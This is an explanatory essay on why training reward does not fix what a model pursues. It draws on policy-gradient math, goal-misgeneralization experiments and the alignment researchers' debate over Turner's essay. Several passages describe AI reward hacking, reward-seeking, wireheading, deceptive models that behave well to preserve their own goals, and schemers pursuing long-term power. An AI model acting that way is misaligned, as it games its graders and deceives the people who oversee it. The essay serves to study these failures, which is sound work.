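# Why alignment researchers can accept a correct principle about learned objectives and still reason against it

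## What does a training reward settle about what a model will pursue?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Much of it concerns training, because a modern model's behaviour comes from training rather than from code written line by line. Developers choose a score, run an algorithm that adjusts the model until it scores well, and then find out how the model behaves. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward, which depends on what the model did. Other kinds of training use a loss, which measures error and which the algorithm reduces.

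Training a model on a reward does not guarantee that the model will want the reward. Alignment researchers have explained in print since at least 2019 why the opposite assumption, the reward-as-goal intuition, is mistaken. Some of them report that colleagues accept the explanation and then argue as if it were false. Others reply that those colleagues are using different words or making a forecast about particular systems. Physics teachers see a pattern similar to the one these researchers describe when students learn Newton's laws, pass the exam, and then explain a thrown ball with the ideas they had before the course. Judging the researchers' complaint requires an exact statement of the correct principle, which follows from how training works.

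### How a reward changes a policy

A reinforcement-learning system repeatedly encounters a situation, takes an action and receives a reward. The policy is the part of the system that turns situations into actions. In current systems it is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. A separate learning algorithm changes these weights based on the rewards. When training stops, the policy can run without the algorithm. The policy's learned objective is the goal, if any, that best describes what it pursues, including in situations unlike those in training.

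The word "agent" tends to blur the distinction between the learning algorithm and the policy it produces. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) quotes the field's classic textbook as saying that an agent "is always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". This is a fair description of the learning algorithm, but applying it to the trained policy makes a further claim, which could be true of one policy and false of another.

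The difference is easiest to see in policy-gradient methods, a widely used family of learning algorithms. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out the basic form, which he named REINFORCE. In its simplest version, the algorithm changes the weights after each trial as follows:

change in weights = learning rate × reward × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

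or, in symbols, Δw = α · r · ∇ log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to action a in situation s. The gradient is the direction in which to move the weights so as to make that action more likely next time. The learning rate α is a small number that sets the size of the step. A reward of 1 moves the weights one step in that direction, a reward of 2 moves them twice as far, a reward of 0 leaves them where they were, and a negative reward moves them the opposite way. Where a single reward arrives at the end of a long episode, the algorithm applies it to every action in the episode, whether or not the action helped.

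Reward appears in this rule once, as a multiplier. The policy does not receive reward as an input unless the designers feed it in. The direction of the update depends on the action and on the features of the situation that the network was already computing when it acted.

Williams proved that the average training step never points in a direction that decreases expected reward, and that it points in the direction of steepest increase if all the weights share one learning rate. He described the system's objective as being to "search the space of all possible weight matrices" for a point where expected reward is highest. The maximising happens in this search, and the policy is the point the search has reached.

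The general form of REINFORCE also subtracts a baseline from the reward. If the baseline is a running average of past rewards, only rewards above that average strengthen an action. Policy-gradient methods like REINFORCE are still heavily used. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) lists three, PPO, RLOO and GRPO, as the usual ways to optimise language models against a proxy reward, which stands in for a goal the designers could not write down exactly.

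### A policy that gets the coin without following it

Suppose a policy has to go either left or right. Going to the side with a coin earns a reward of 1, and going to the other side earns 0. The coin is always on the right during training. For each option, the policy's input includes two features, "coin" for whether the coin is there and "right" for whether the option is on the right. A feature's strength is the size of the number it contributes to the input. Let "coin" have strength 1 and "right" have strength 2.

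The policy multiplies each feature difference between the two options by a weight, adds the results to get a score s, and goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^−s), the logistic function. Both weights start at zero, so s is zero and the policy goes right half the time at first.

Williams worked out the update for this kind of unit. When the policy goes right and is rewarded, each weight grows by α × r × (1 − p) × the feature difference, where p is the probability of going right. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the first success changes the weights by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 × (1, 2), which is (0.05, 0.10). The score is now 0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 = 0.25, and the probability of going right rises from 0.5 to 0.562. The next success adds about (0.044, 0.088). Going left brings no reward, so the weights stay the same. The steps shrink as the policy improves, but each one adds to the two weights in the ratio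 1:2, because both features were present on every rewarded trial and one was twice as strong.

After about 300 successes, the weights reach (1, 2). The score in training is then 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, and the policy goes right with probability 0.993. Anyone who tested it on the training situations would conclude it had learned to get the coin.

If the coin is now on the left, the coin feature counts against going right, while "right" counts for it as before, giving −1 + 4 = 3. The policy goes right, away from the coin, with probability 0.953. More training of the same kind would not help, because the weights would keep growing in the same ratio. By the time they reached (2, 4), the policy would go right with probability 0.998 when the coin was on the left.

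If we swap the strengths, so that "coin" has 2 and "right" has 1, and change nothing else, the weights grow to (2, 1). The training score is again 5, and the policy again goes right in training with probability 0.993. But when the coin is on the left, this policy follows it with probability 0.953. The reward function and the score were the same in both cases, so someone with a perfect record of the two could not tell the policy that follows coins from the one that runs right.

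Another version of the example adds a third feature, "the grader will mark this correct", where the grader is whatever assigns the reward. This feature has strength 2, while "coin" and "right" have strength 1 each. In training all three agree, and the weights grow in the ratio 1:1:2. If the weights are (1, 1, 2) and the coin is on the right but the grader favours the left, the grader feature contributes 2 × 2 = 4 towards going left and the other two contribute 1 + 1 = 2 towards going right. The policy then follows the grader with probability 0.881. This is a minimal case of reward-seeking, which means choosing actions because of beliefs about what the grader rewards. The same update rule produced both this policy and the one that ran right.

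The strengths in the coin example are stipulated. In a real network they depend on its architecture, its earlier training and the data, and researchers study them as "availability". *Sometimes less is more* (2026), following Hermann and colleagues, distinguishes a feature's availability, the ease with which a model extracts and uses it, from its predictivity, the share of training examples in which it agrees with the right answer. Both features in the coin example have perfect predictivity and differ only in availability. Availability is hard to measure outside toy data, but its effects can be observed. For *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), researchers trained image classifiers to recognise birds against backgrounds that also hinted at the answer. They held the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. The classifiers relied on the background more than a statistically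 ideal classifier would have, which suggests that the background was more available.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ran an experiment similar to the coin example but larger. They trained agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, then put each agent in mazes with two objects, in 276 different pairings, and recorded which object it reached first. Training had not specified which object the agents should choose, but their choices were still coherent. For the 108 agents with the simplest training, preference scores fitted to some of the pairings correctly predicted which object was reached first more often in about 90% of the rest. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents that had learned one goal and then trained on another still partly preferred the first.

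Brown and Young predicted these preferences with a logistic choice over weighted features, where the weights grow faster for more salient features. This is the coin policy with more features. Their model has 57 fitted numbers, while each agent has 4.8 million parameters. It predicted preferences from training history better than the alternatives they tried, though not perfectly, and only for one architecture and one kind of task. So people can find out what a policy will pursue by looking at the features and the training history as well as the reward.

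### The principle

The reward or loss determines how training updates a model's parameters. What the trained model pursues, if anything, is a separate empirical question.

Reward matters because training on it removes policies that score badly in the situations training contains. It does not choose among the policies that score well there, and how many of those remain depends on the situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalises this in a pair of theorems. Call a situation distinguishing if a policy can do as well as possible on a proxy goal there while falling well short on the true one, as with a coin on the left. Ordinary training maximises average reward and stops somewhat short of the best possible score. One theorem shows that if distinguishing situations are rarer in training than that shortfall allows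 for, some policy passes training and still pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment, at the true goal's expense. Whether training finds such a policy depends on which policies the network tends to learn, which the theorem does not cover.

Their second theorem, by contrast, suggests that a reward settles much more about what a model will pursue when training includes enough situations that distinguish the proxy from the true goal. Suppose an adversary picks the training situations to maximise the policy's regret, its shortfall from the best achievable reward. A policy that pursues the proxy then keeps meeting situations where it fails, and any policy that comes close to the best possible result must also do well on the true goal. The guarantee holds only if designers can train in those situations and the reward there favours the true goal. In grid-world experiments, existing approximations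 to the method reduced pursuit of the proxy but did not always eliminate it.

The principle rules out inferring that a model pursues a reward just because it was trained on it, but it doesn't imply that models will not pursue reward. A researcher may have other grounds for expecting them to. *Physics of RL*, an essay built on a toy mathematical model, offers one based on the fact that every task has a grader, while other goals vary by task. If thinking about the grader raises the score, and that habit carries over between tasks at least as well as task-specific skills do, then more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to prevail. The essay acknowledges that the model's assumptions are strong. There are also direct measurements. For example, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) found that one OpenAI model sided more with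 its grader as training went on.

### From red doors to the cognition-updater

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced most of the vocabulary for this question. It distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what the system optimizes for. A designer optimizes a bottle cap to keep water in, but the cap does not search for ways to keep water in. The paper reserves "optimizer" for a system that internally searches through options for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A learning algorithm is one such system, which the paper calls the base optimizer, and its criterion, such as expected reward, is the base objective. Training may sometimes produce a network that runs its own search. That network is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and the criterion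 it searches by is its mesa-objective. Programmers specify the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective happened to produce good performance in training.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrated the gap with a maze in which every door is red during training and the agent earns a reward for reaching a door. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, that agent might go to the doors or to the red objects. They also compared training with evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness but produced people who sometimes decide against having children, though they did not expect the comparison to survive close scrutiny. The principle behind both examples also applies outside mesa-optimization, since the coin policy above has only two weights and does no search, yet still runs the wrong way.

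The red door was a thought experiment, but *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a real experiment. It used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left, must get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end. The researchers called this goal misgeneralization, a term that the alignment researcher Rohin Shah had proposed. It means that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but earns little reward, because it appears to pursue something other than the intended objective.

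A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), suggests that the coin mattered little. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%, by running into it on the way. The trained agent's better survival skills might account for the difference.

Two findings from the original study bear on what we can infer from a reward. First, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. The toy example suggests why, since a rewarded trip to a left-hand coin changes the weights in proportion to (+1, −2), raising the weight on "coin" and lowering the weight on "right". Second, two parts of the network learned different things. The actor picks the moves, while the critic estimates how much reward lies ahead and helps to train the actor. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the end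 wall, with or without a coin. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. One training run on one reward had left the actor and critic tracking two different stand-ins for the coin.

In another test by Langosco and colleagues, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. The agent followed colour over shape, whereas Brown and Young usually found the reverse. A designer who knew only the reward could not have predicted either result. Langosco and colleagues also stated explicitly that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization. The experiments showed behaviour that fits a wrong goal, but did not establish whether the agent was carrying out any search internally.

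Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, dropped any reference to the model's internal workings from the definition. They counted a model's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the model could be viewed as doing that task well, even if it neither represented the goal nor desired it. They also required that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which excluded plain incompetence.

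One of their cases comes close to directly testing the reward-as-goal intuition. An agent earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and during training an expert bot accompanied it and showed it the way. The researchers then swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this bot and collected negative rewards, even though its observations at every step included its past reward. Another case involved no reinforcement learning. The researchers gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which the model asks for two unknown values before evaluating an expression. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it still asked, "What's 6?"

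The alignment researcher Alex Turner made the point most bluntly in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. Turner argued that deep reinforcement learning will not produce agents that value reward intrinsically and above all else. He also argued that reward is better understood as a tool for shaping the network than as a statement of how good an outcome is, and suggested calling it a "cognition-updater" to avoid the pleasant associations of the word "reward".

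His main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do this, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. If the robot later works out what the button does, it will know that pressing the button would strengthen its tendency to press it again. But training has never strengthened a tendency to choose actions for that effect, so Turner saw no reason for the robot to start. To the objection that training selects for high reward and therefore for agents that seek it, he replied that training selects just as strongly for everything that accompanied reward in training, such as reaching the goal or, if the goal is the only red object, reaching red objects.

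That reply is sound and restates the coin example. Turner's first claim, that agents will not come to value reward above all, goes further. It is a forecast that depends on reward-related features being weak or absent while the task-related ones take hold. In the toy policy, a strong grader feature reverses the result. Turner acknowledged that reward can be an agent's target and that some people seem to value it. He also said that a broad range of training tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, because the tasks have them in common, and that he had not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model, which is now the usual case. In September 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that learn without a model of their environment. People still disagree about whether the essay corrected a common error or restated what its readers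 already knew.

### Misconception and conceptual change

Researchers who study how people learn science use the terms "misconception" and "conceptual change" for this kind of problem. A misconception is a mistaken idea that produces systematic errors, as distinct from a slip or a gap in knowledge. Someone who hastily writes "the model wants reward" and withdraws it when asked has slipped. A newcomer who has never met the distinction between reward and learned objective has a gap. Someone with the misconception would keep inferring "wants it" from "trained on it" across different problems. Conceptual change is learning that requires reorganising existing ideas, as distinct from adding facts to them. Learning the boiling point of ethanol adds a fact, but learning that a moving body needs no force to keep it moving requires a student to rebuild the connections between force, motion and rest.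 Giving up the reward-as-goal intuition looks more like conceptual change, because it requires changing how "reward", "goal" and "agent" relate to one another. Both terms come from work on people learning subjects such as physics and biology, so applying them to alignment researchers is an inference.

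## Do alignment researchers reason against a principle they accept?

The complaint is that the same researcher agrees that training on a reward does not settle what a model will pursue, and then draws a conclusion that holds only if it does. Researchers who never accepted the principle are a different problem, because they are either uninformed or disagree. Most of the public evidence comes from the comments on Turner's 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field. Among those who replied to Turner there were Evan Hubinger and Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper that separated the base objective from the mesa-objective.

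### What Turner and others reported

Turner wrote in the comments that he was frustrated by how people responded when he explained that reward shapes the computations inside a model. Some told him that this was obvious, that everyone knew it or that they had already thought of it. Then some of those people kept making what he regarded as the mistakes he had explained.

He thought it unlikely that alignment researchers in general understood the principle but failed to use it, and he did not conclude that these people had done so. He thought few people had "deeply internalized" the point, and that some who said they had were wrong. He acknowledged that he might be misunderstanding a small fraction of them.

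Another commenter on *Reward is not the optimization target*, who also often had to explain the point, thought that listeners understood it but that it "mostly hasn't propagated into some parts of their other reasoning about alignment". Turner later wrote, similarly, that people have stored the fact that a model can learn the wrong goal without updating their other beliefs. When someone points out a resulting mistake, they can cite the stored fact and say that they don't hold the mistaken belief in general.

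Turner offered two cases, both private and anonymous. He asked a senior researcher what would result from a particular training scenario, and the researcher made an error of this kind and acknowledged it. Another respected researcher "seemingly slipped" on the point some time after discussing the essay with him. The first case is stronger evidence because the researcher acknowledged the error. Someone who had meant something else or had a considered disagreement would presumably have said so. But Turner did not publish the scenario or the answer, or say whether the senior researcher had accepted the principle beforehand.

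People's accounts of their own confusion are easier to trust than their accounts of other people's confusion. A reviewer of Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* had first met the idea in *Risks from Learned Optimization* and could "parrot back" terms like "base optimizer" and "mesa-optimizer" without understanding them. Some months later the reviewer read Turner's essay, "and then it clicked". The reviewer also admitted making the mistakes Turner described. Turner wrote that he had completed a PhD on the theory of reinforcement learning and still believed that trained agents tried to optimise reward. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who disagreed with much of the essay, said that he too had once used the premise in the mistaken way.

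These admissions show that able people have held the reward-as-goal intuition, and that at least one of them knew the correct vocabulary at the time. But all three were recalling a confusion that had since cleared up, and hindsight can make past thinking seem more confused than it was. None of them recalls accepting the principle and then arguing against it.

### "Most serious alignment researchers understand"

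Hubinger replied that *Risks from Learned Optimization* had been "extremely explicit" that nobody knew how to produce an agent that actually optimises for a specified reward. He agreed that many alignment researchers used to make the mistake, but he thought that most serious ones understood the distinction by 2022 and that Turner was wrong to claim otherwise.

There is good evidence that the idea was available before Turner's essay. On the podcast AXRP in February 2021, Hubinger distinguished matching the loss function to human goals from matching the model's actual objective to the loss function. A commenter on Turner's essay pointed to a 2019 report by Eric Drexler with a section headed "Reinforcement learning systems are not equivalent to reward-seeking agents". Turner reread an earlier essay, *Utility ≠ Reward*, and raised his estimate of how well some people had understood the idea.

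The argument over who made the point first came up again in December 2023, in a discussion on the related site LessWrong called *How do you feel about LessWrong these days?* One participant, evidently Turner, complained of often hearing that "most people already understood that reward is not the optimization target". Another answered that people had made the essay's points by 2019, and cited their own post from December 2019. The post described a network that was trained to navigate a world of chests and keys and heads for the nearest key because doing so usually leads to reward. The same participant remembered that many readers had disagreed with this framing. Early publication shows when researchers could have learned the principle, but not how many did or whether they used it.

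Van Merwijk claimed not only that the 2019 paper had the principle first, but that the principle was "completely core" to its account of deception. In that account, a model that understands its training behaves well so that training will leave its own objective in place. This makes sense only if training reinforces whatever computation produced the good behaviour, including computation that serves some other goal. Turner granted that van Merwijk and his coauthors had a good working grasp of this, but he doubted whether people applied it when they talked about training as "selecting for high-reward models".

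Van Merwijk had much the same experience as Turner. He was still sometimes surprised that people who had read *Risks from Learned Optimization* found certain wireheading scenarios plausible. (Wireheading means that an agent takes control of its own reward signal.) He had been correcting people on such matters for some time and had expected the paper to settle them, but for many readers it had not. This is probably the best corroboration of Turner's complaint, because van Merwijk was arguing that Turner had said nothing new.

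Van Merwijk explained the pattern differently. A writer who grasps an idea tends to think that the explanation that worked for them contains the insight and that earlier ones lacked it. The next reader fails to get the idea from the new explanation, works it out alone, and writes another. Van Merwijk argued that if people kept making the mistake after Turner had explained it, then Turner's explanation had not conveyed the idea to them, just as the 2019 paper had not conveyed it to Turner. On this account, the people who called the point obvious had matched it to something they already believed, which may have been a different idea.

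Ngo thought that fewer people were making the mistake than Turner expected, including in mainstream reinforcement learning. Turner had called any reasoning that starts from reward optimisation suspect, which assumes that the people doing it used the premise in the mistaken way. Ngo urged him to look for charitable readings that made their reasoning consistent with the principle, and asked whether the essay led to any specific disagreement with a threat model that the researcher Ajeya Cotra had recently published. Turner replied that he had considered combing through Cotra's post for disagreements, but had chosen to offer a new way of thinking because he expected people to get defensive. That choice was tactful, but it meant that nobody produced the most useful evidence, a set of published arguments with the faulty step marked in each.

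The disagreement over how many researchers understand the principle may come partly from different standards, as Turner suggested in a footnote. For him, a person "gets it" if they do not keep making statements that contradict the principle. He guessed that Ngo might count anyone who would admit the principle if pressed. Hubinger could then be right that most serious researchers understand it, judged by what they say when asked, while Turner is right that few do, judged by what they write unprompted. If both are right, the complaint is correct, because people who meet only the looser standard accept the principle and still reason against it.

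### What exactly did people agree to?

Whether someone has contradicted the principle also depends on which claim they accepted. Turner's essay claimed both that trained agents will not come to value reward above all and that reward should not be regarded as expressing a goal in the first place. Van Merwijk thought the second claim was a matter of terminology. He wrote two descriptions of reinforcement learning that were identical, except that one called the reward function an objective and the other denied that it was, and asked what difference there was in the mechanism they described. The commenter who thought the point hadn't spread was also less convinced that calling reward an objective is incorrect. Counting every researcher who calls reward an "objective" as mistaken would therefore include people who understand the mechanism correctly.

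The claim about what agents will value can be weakened in a similar way. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, a 2023 post, restates it as the claim that a policy trained with current methods does not necessarily act to maximise the reward function. Its author found this version "more intuitively obvious, but also somewhat less interesting". The restatement is close to the principle, whereas Turner's original is a forecast. Someone who mistakes the forecast for the restatement and replies "yes, that's obvious" can consistently go on expecting agents to seek reward. To Turner, this would look like the sequence he described.

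Others reject the forecast outright. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question posted in 2024, cites the pseudonymous writer gwern as arguing against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. This disagreement is about how particular algorithms behave, so better wording would not resolve it.

### Passages that people argued over

A few of the accusations concern specific texts, and there the accused or their defenders had something definite to answer.

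Turner cited *Reward is Enough*, which Richard Sutton co-wrote, as proof that reinforcement-learning researchers did not understand the principle. *Reward is Enough* proposes that maximising reward is enough to produce behaviour that shows most of the abilities we associate with intelligence. Turner had searched for fifteen minutes and found no one in the field making the obvious objection. Ngo replied that reward could produce such behaviour whether or not the trained policy pursued reward. He said Turner's charge was like accusing biologists of misunderstanding evolution because they describe it as optimising for genetic fitness, when humans do not pursue fitness. Turner reread the paper, concluded that he had misread part of it and provisionally retracted his comment, but he still thought that Sutton and his co-authors missed the key points.

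Turner defended his reading of another text, a paper on animal learning quoted in an appendix to *Reward is not the optimization target*. The paper gives "optimizing the average rate of acquisition of net rewards" as a goal that an animal might have. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, argued that this was correct as written, because "rewards" there meant things the animal values, such as tasty food. Turner took the word to mean a signal in the brain. He conceded that if Filan was right, he had misread the passage, but they did not settle the question.

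Turner criticized a 2019 blog post by Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov for saying that systems trained with reinforcement learning "only optimize features specified in the reward function". Taken literally, this is false of the coin policy that runs right. Shah, who evidently wrote the reply, agreed that the sentence was not literally true but called it a reasonable shorthand for something that was. He was confident that he had understood the principle by late 2021, because almost every example his team built for its work on goal misgeneralization had required predicting in advance how a model would fail to pursue its reward. Those predictions are better evidence than a statement of agreement, since nobody can make them without using the principle. Turner accepted that Shah had understood it but objected that the sentence would mislead readers. Shah doubted that it would mislead the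 machine-learning researchers he had written it for. He thought this more likely than he had a year earlier, though, because he had since seen Turner make the point to some of them, and they had taken longer to get it than he expected.

The most prominent person Turner accused was Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner. In a retrospective on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner reported that Bengio had shown a slide at an alignment workshop that repeated the mistake. Turner challenged him during questions, and Bengio was "incredulous" that he disagreed. They talked afterwards and Turner sent him the essay, but Bengio disagreed with it too.

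A commenter who signs as "Lauren (often wrong)" suspected a misunderstanding. On this reading, Bengio meant that the training process searches for a policy that maximises reward, as far as the process can tell, while Turner meant that the resulting policy need not have taken reward as its goal. Both statements are true. Turner replied that he was pretty sure Bengio was talking about trained policies and how they would behave outside their training situations. The next slide had cited *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, which Turner took to argue for a very strong version of that claim. Turner added that Bengio later seemed to back down, but in a way that did not fit the slides, so he was unsure of Bengio's overall position.

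The citation on the next slide favours Turner's reading, since a paper about agents interfering with their rewards concerns what agents do and not only how training selects them. But we have only Turner's account of the talk and the conversation. Even if he understood Bengio perfectly, the episode is a poor example of the complaint, because Bengio read the essay and rejected it. Bengio may have been wrong, or may have had his own reasons for the forecast, but Turner does not describe him accepting the principle and then forgetting it.

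In December 2025, Turner wrote in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* that prominent thinkers had confidently forecast disaster in 2022 on the basis of reward optimisation, and that they "seemed to assume it would happen by the definition of RL". Arguing from the definition would be a mistake. But Turner is judging how other people reached their forecast, and the same forecast can rest on an argument that doesn't use the definition.

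### A complaint without a base rate

Everyone quoted so far chose to take part in a public argument, mostly on two websites with overlapping readers. The people deciding whether a remark was an error were also parties to the dispute. Turner had an essay to defend, and Hubinger and van Merwijk had a paper. Nobody gave the arguments to judges who did not know who had written them. When challenged, Turner went back to two of the papers he had criticised, partly withdrew his charge against *Reward is Enough*, and stood by his reading of the animal-learning paper.

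It is also unknown how often the error occurs. Turner wrote that he was having to explain these points every week, but someone known for correcting a particular mistake will meet it more often than most people do, and will be quicker to recognise it in an ambiguous sentence. To estimate a rate from his experience, we would need to know how many arguments about trained models he heard in those weeks and how many of them used the principle correctly. It would also help to know how often the same researchers misapply other principles they accept. If they do so at a similar rate, their errors about reward don't need a special explanation.

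The closest survey measured whether AI experts were familiar with safety concepts, not whether they reasoned against principles they accepted. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) reported that only 21% of the 111 experts surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different final goals would share some sub-goals, such as staying in operation. So when an AI expert from outside the safety field equates reward with goal, a gap in knowledge is a serious possibility. The survey is little help in judging alignment researchers, most of whom have certainly heard the field's terms. Having heard a term is also a weak test of understanding, which the reviewer who could parrot back "mesa-optimizer" would have passed.

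The public evidence justifies taking the complaint seriously, mainly because van Merwijk and the unnamed commenter reported similar experiences even though they disagreed with parts of Turner's case. But it includes no documented case of a named researcher who accepted the principle, argued against it and later agreed that they had done so. The closest case is the anonymous senior researcher Turner describes.

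### Five explanations

A researcher might agree with the principle one month and say the next, "This model was trained to win human approval, so once it is capable enough it will deceive people to get their approval." At least five explanations are possible, and more than one can be true of the same person.

The researcher may have learned the principle only as words. They can define a mesa-objective but could not work out why a policy rewarded for getting a coin might run to the right instead. The reviewer's account of parroting terms describes this, and van Merwijk's theory of failed explanations predicts it would be common.

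They may instead know the principle but not have recalled it. They could explain the coin policy, but a question about approval and deception didn't remind them of it. If so, a brief reminder should be enough for them to notice the gap in the argument. Turner's senior researcher, who acknowledged the error, may have been in this position.

Researchers may also remember the principle but have an intuition that outweighs it. "Trained to win approval" sounds like "wants approval", and the inference feels right even to someone who could refute it. A reminder would then help less than if they had forgotten the principle, and the error should return when they are hurried or distracted. The error Turner's colleague made after discussing the essay with him would fit this explanation, but it would fit a failure of recall equally well.

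A researcher who says "to get their approval" may be using shorthand for the claim that training favours whatever behaviour people approve of, including deceptive behaviour they fail to detect. In that case, the researcher would say something consistent with the principle if asked to restate the sentence without the shorthand. Shah defended his blog post along these lines, calling the disputed sentence shorthand for something true, though he did not write out the longer version.

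Finally, the speaker may disagree on substance. They may accept that training for approval does not by itself make a model want approval, but expect this model to want it for some further reason. For example, Paul Christiano argues in the same comments that policies that aim at reward will tend to outscore those that aim at the task. Someone with such a reason can state it when asked, and will give a different forecast for a model it does not apply to.

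## When is an argument about reward-seeking a mistake, and when is it a forecast?

Christiano and Turner make opposing forecasts about reward-seeking. At least one may turn out wrong, but neither has to come from confusion about what a reward does. To show that someone has a misconception, a critic has to find a step in their argument that would be wrong no matter how models behave.

### Inferences that fail

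The claim "Reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers by definition" contains such a step. The definition describes the problem that the learning algorithm works on. The algorithm that trained the coin policy fitted this definition, yet the policy it produced ran away from the coin. Turner found the same inference in "List of Lethalities", Eliezer Yudkowsky's widely read 2022 argument that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, and complained that nobody else had objected to it there.

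Some systems do pursue predicted reward. One example is a program that looks ahead through possible moves and picks those with the highest predicted reward. Turner has acknowledged that AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, also pursues reward. But this follows from how those systems choose their actions, and someone who knows only that developers trained a system on a reward does not know how it chooses.

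The opposite mistake is to argue that models will not seek reward because reward is not the optimization target. The principle removes one reason for expecting reward-seeking but does not affect the others. In December 2025, Turner separated three claims that his original essay had not distinguished: that reward is not the target by definition, that realistic reward functions do not represent goals, and that systems trained by reinforcement learning won't primarily optimize their reward signal. He said the first two would still be true if someone did train a reward optimizer. The third therefore needs separate evidence.

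Another mistake is to infer reward-seeking from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, reported having had too many conversations with people who confused the two. A boat-racing program that spins in circles to collect points is reward hacking, although it has no concept of reward. Conversely, a model might consider hard-coding the answers to a test, decide that a grader would probably catch it, and solve the problem properly. That model is reward-seeking, although its behaviour is exactly what the designers wanted.

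### The argument from selection

The valid case for expecting reward-seeking starts from the update rule. Suppose that on each attempt a policy either thinks about what the grader wants, with probability p, or does not. Let R₁ be its average reward when it does and R₀ its average reward when it doesn't. If we treat this as one more choice that the policy makes, Williams's rule changes the log-odds of thinking about the grader, ln(p/(1 − p)), by an average of

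α · p(1 − p) · (R₁ − R₀)

per attempt. With a learning rate α of 0.1 and a reward advantage of 0.2, the change is about 0.0002 when the policy thinks about the grader on 1% of attempts, and 0.005 when it does so on half of them. The habit grows slowly while it is rare and then about 25 times faster. If p is zero it never grows, and if thinking about the grader lowers the reward, it shrinks.

So the argument depends on two premises, that the model sometimes thinks about the grader and that these thoughts raise the reward compared with whatever the policy does otherwise. The second premise is plausible wherever graders make mistakes. In a coding task, for example, a model that aims to satisfy the grader can pass a faulty test that a model aiming to write correct code will fail.

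The product p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀) is the covariance between the habit and the reward. Biologists use covariance the same way in the Price equation, which uses a trait's association with reproductive success to predict how the trait spreads. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applied the equation to reinforcement learning. It trained a small policy on a reward that depended only on the hidden quality of each action, and gave some actions a trait that was correlated with quality but absent from the reward function. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. When no action displayed the trait, training could not change it. This supports Christiano's argument, since reward-seeking could spread without anyone rewarding it directly. But running to the right could spread the same way.

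Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, worked out more generally which motivations this process favours. They treat a motivation as a pattern in the model that promotes actions expected to lead to some outcome. Their example is a coding model whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model, a second network that judges the output. Their causal graph runs from the model's actions to those two scores, then to the reward, then to the pattern's influence in the deployed model, and finally to the consequences of that influence in the world. To predict whether training will strengthen a motivation, they find its target on the graph and ask whether competently pursuing that target would increase the pattern's influence.

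Suppose a model is motivated to raise the reward recorded in a log file. If it edits the file, the reward that training uses stays the same, so training doesn't strengthen the motivation. But if its best option is to pass the tests, which raises both rewards, training will strengthen the motivation. Whether training strengthens a motivation therefore depends on whether acting on it affects something that causes selection.

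On their graph, three families of motivation can score as high as possible:

- Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment or something that closely causes it. Reward-seekers are the best-known members.
- Schemers want something that being deployed would help them get, such as long-term power, and they earn reward as a means to it.
- Kludges are bundles of narrower motivations, such as one for each type of grader, that together produce the highest-scoring behaviour.

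Mallen and Shlegeris note that a model that tries to do what its developers intended may score below fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges if the reward is flawed. But the graph can't be used to predict which of those three families training will produce, because they all earn the same reward. To choose among them, Mallen and Shlegeris consider what they call implicit priors, meaning everything that makes a motivation likely apart from its score. One general goal may take fewer parameters to represent than a bundle of special ones, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. There are many more possible long-term goals than ways to want reward, which favours schemers. Narrow habits need less reasoning, which favours kludges.

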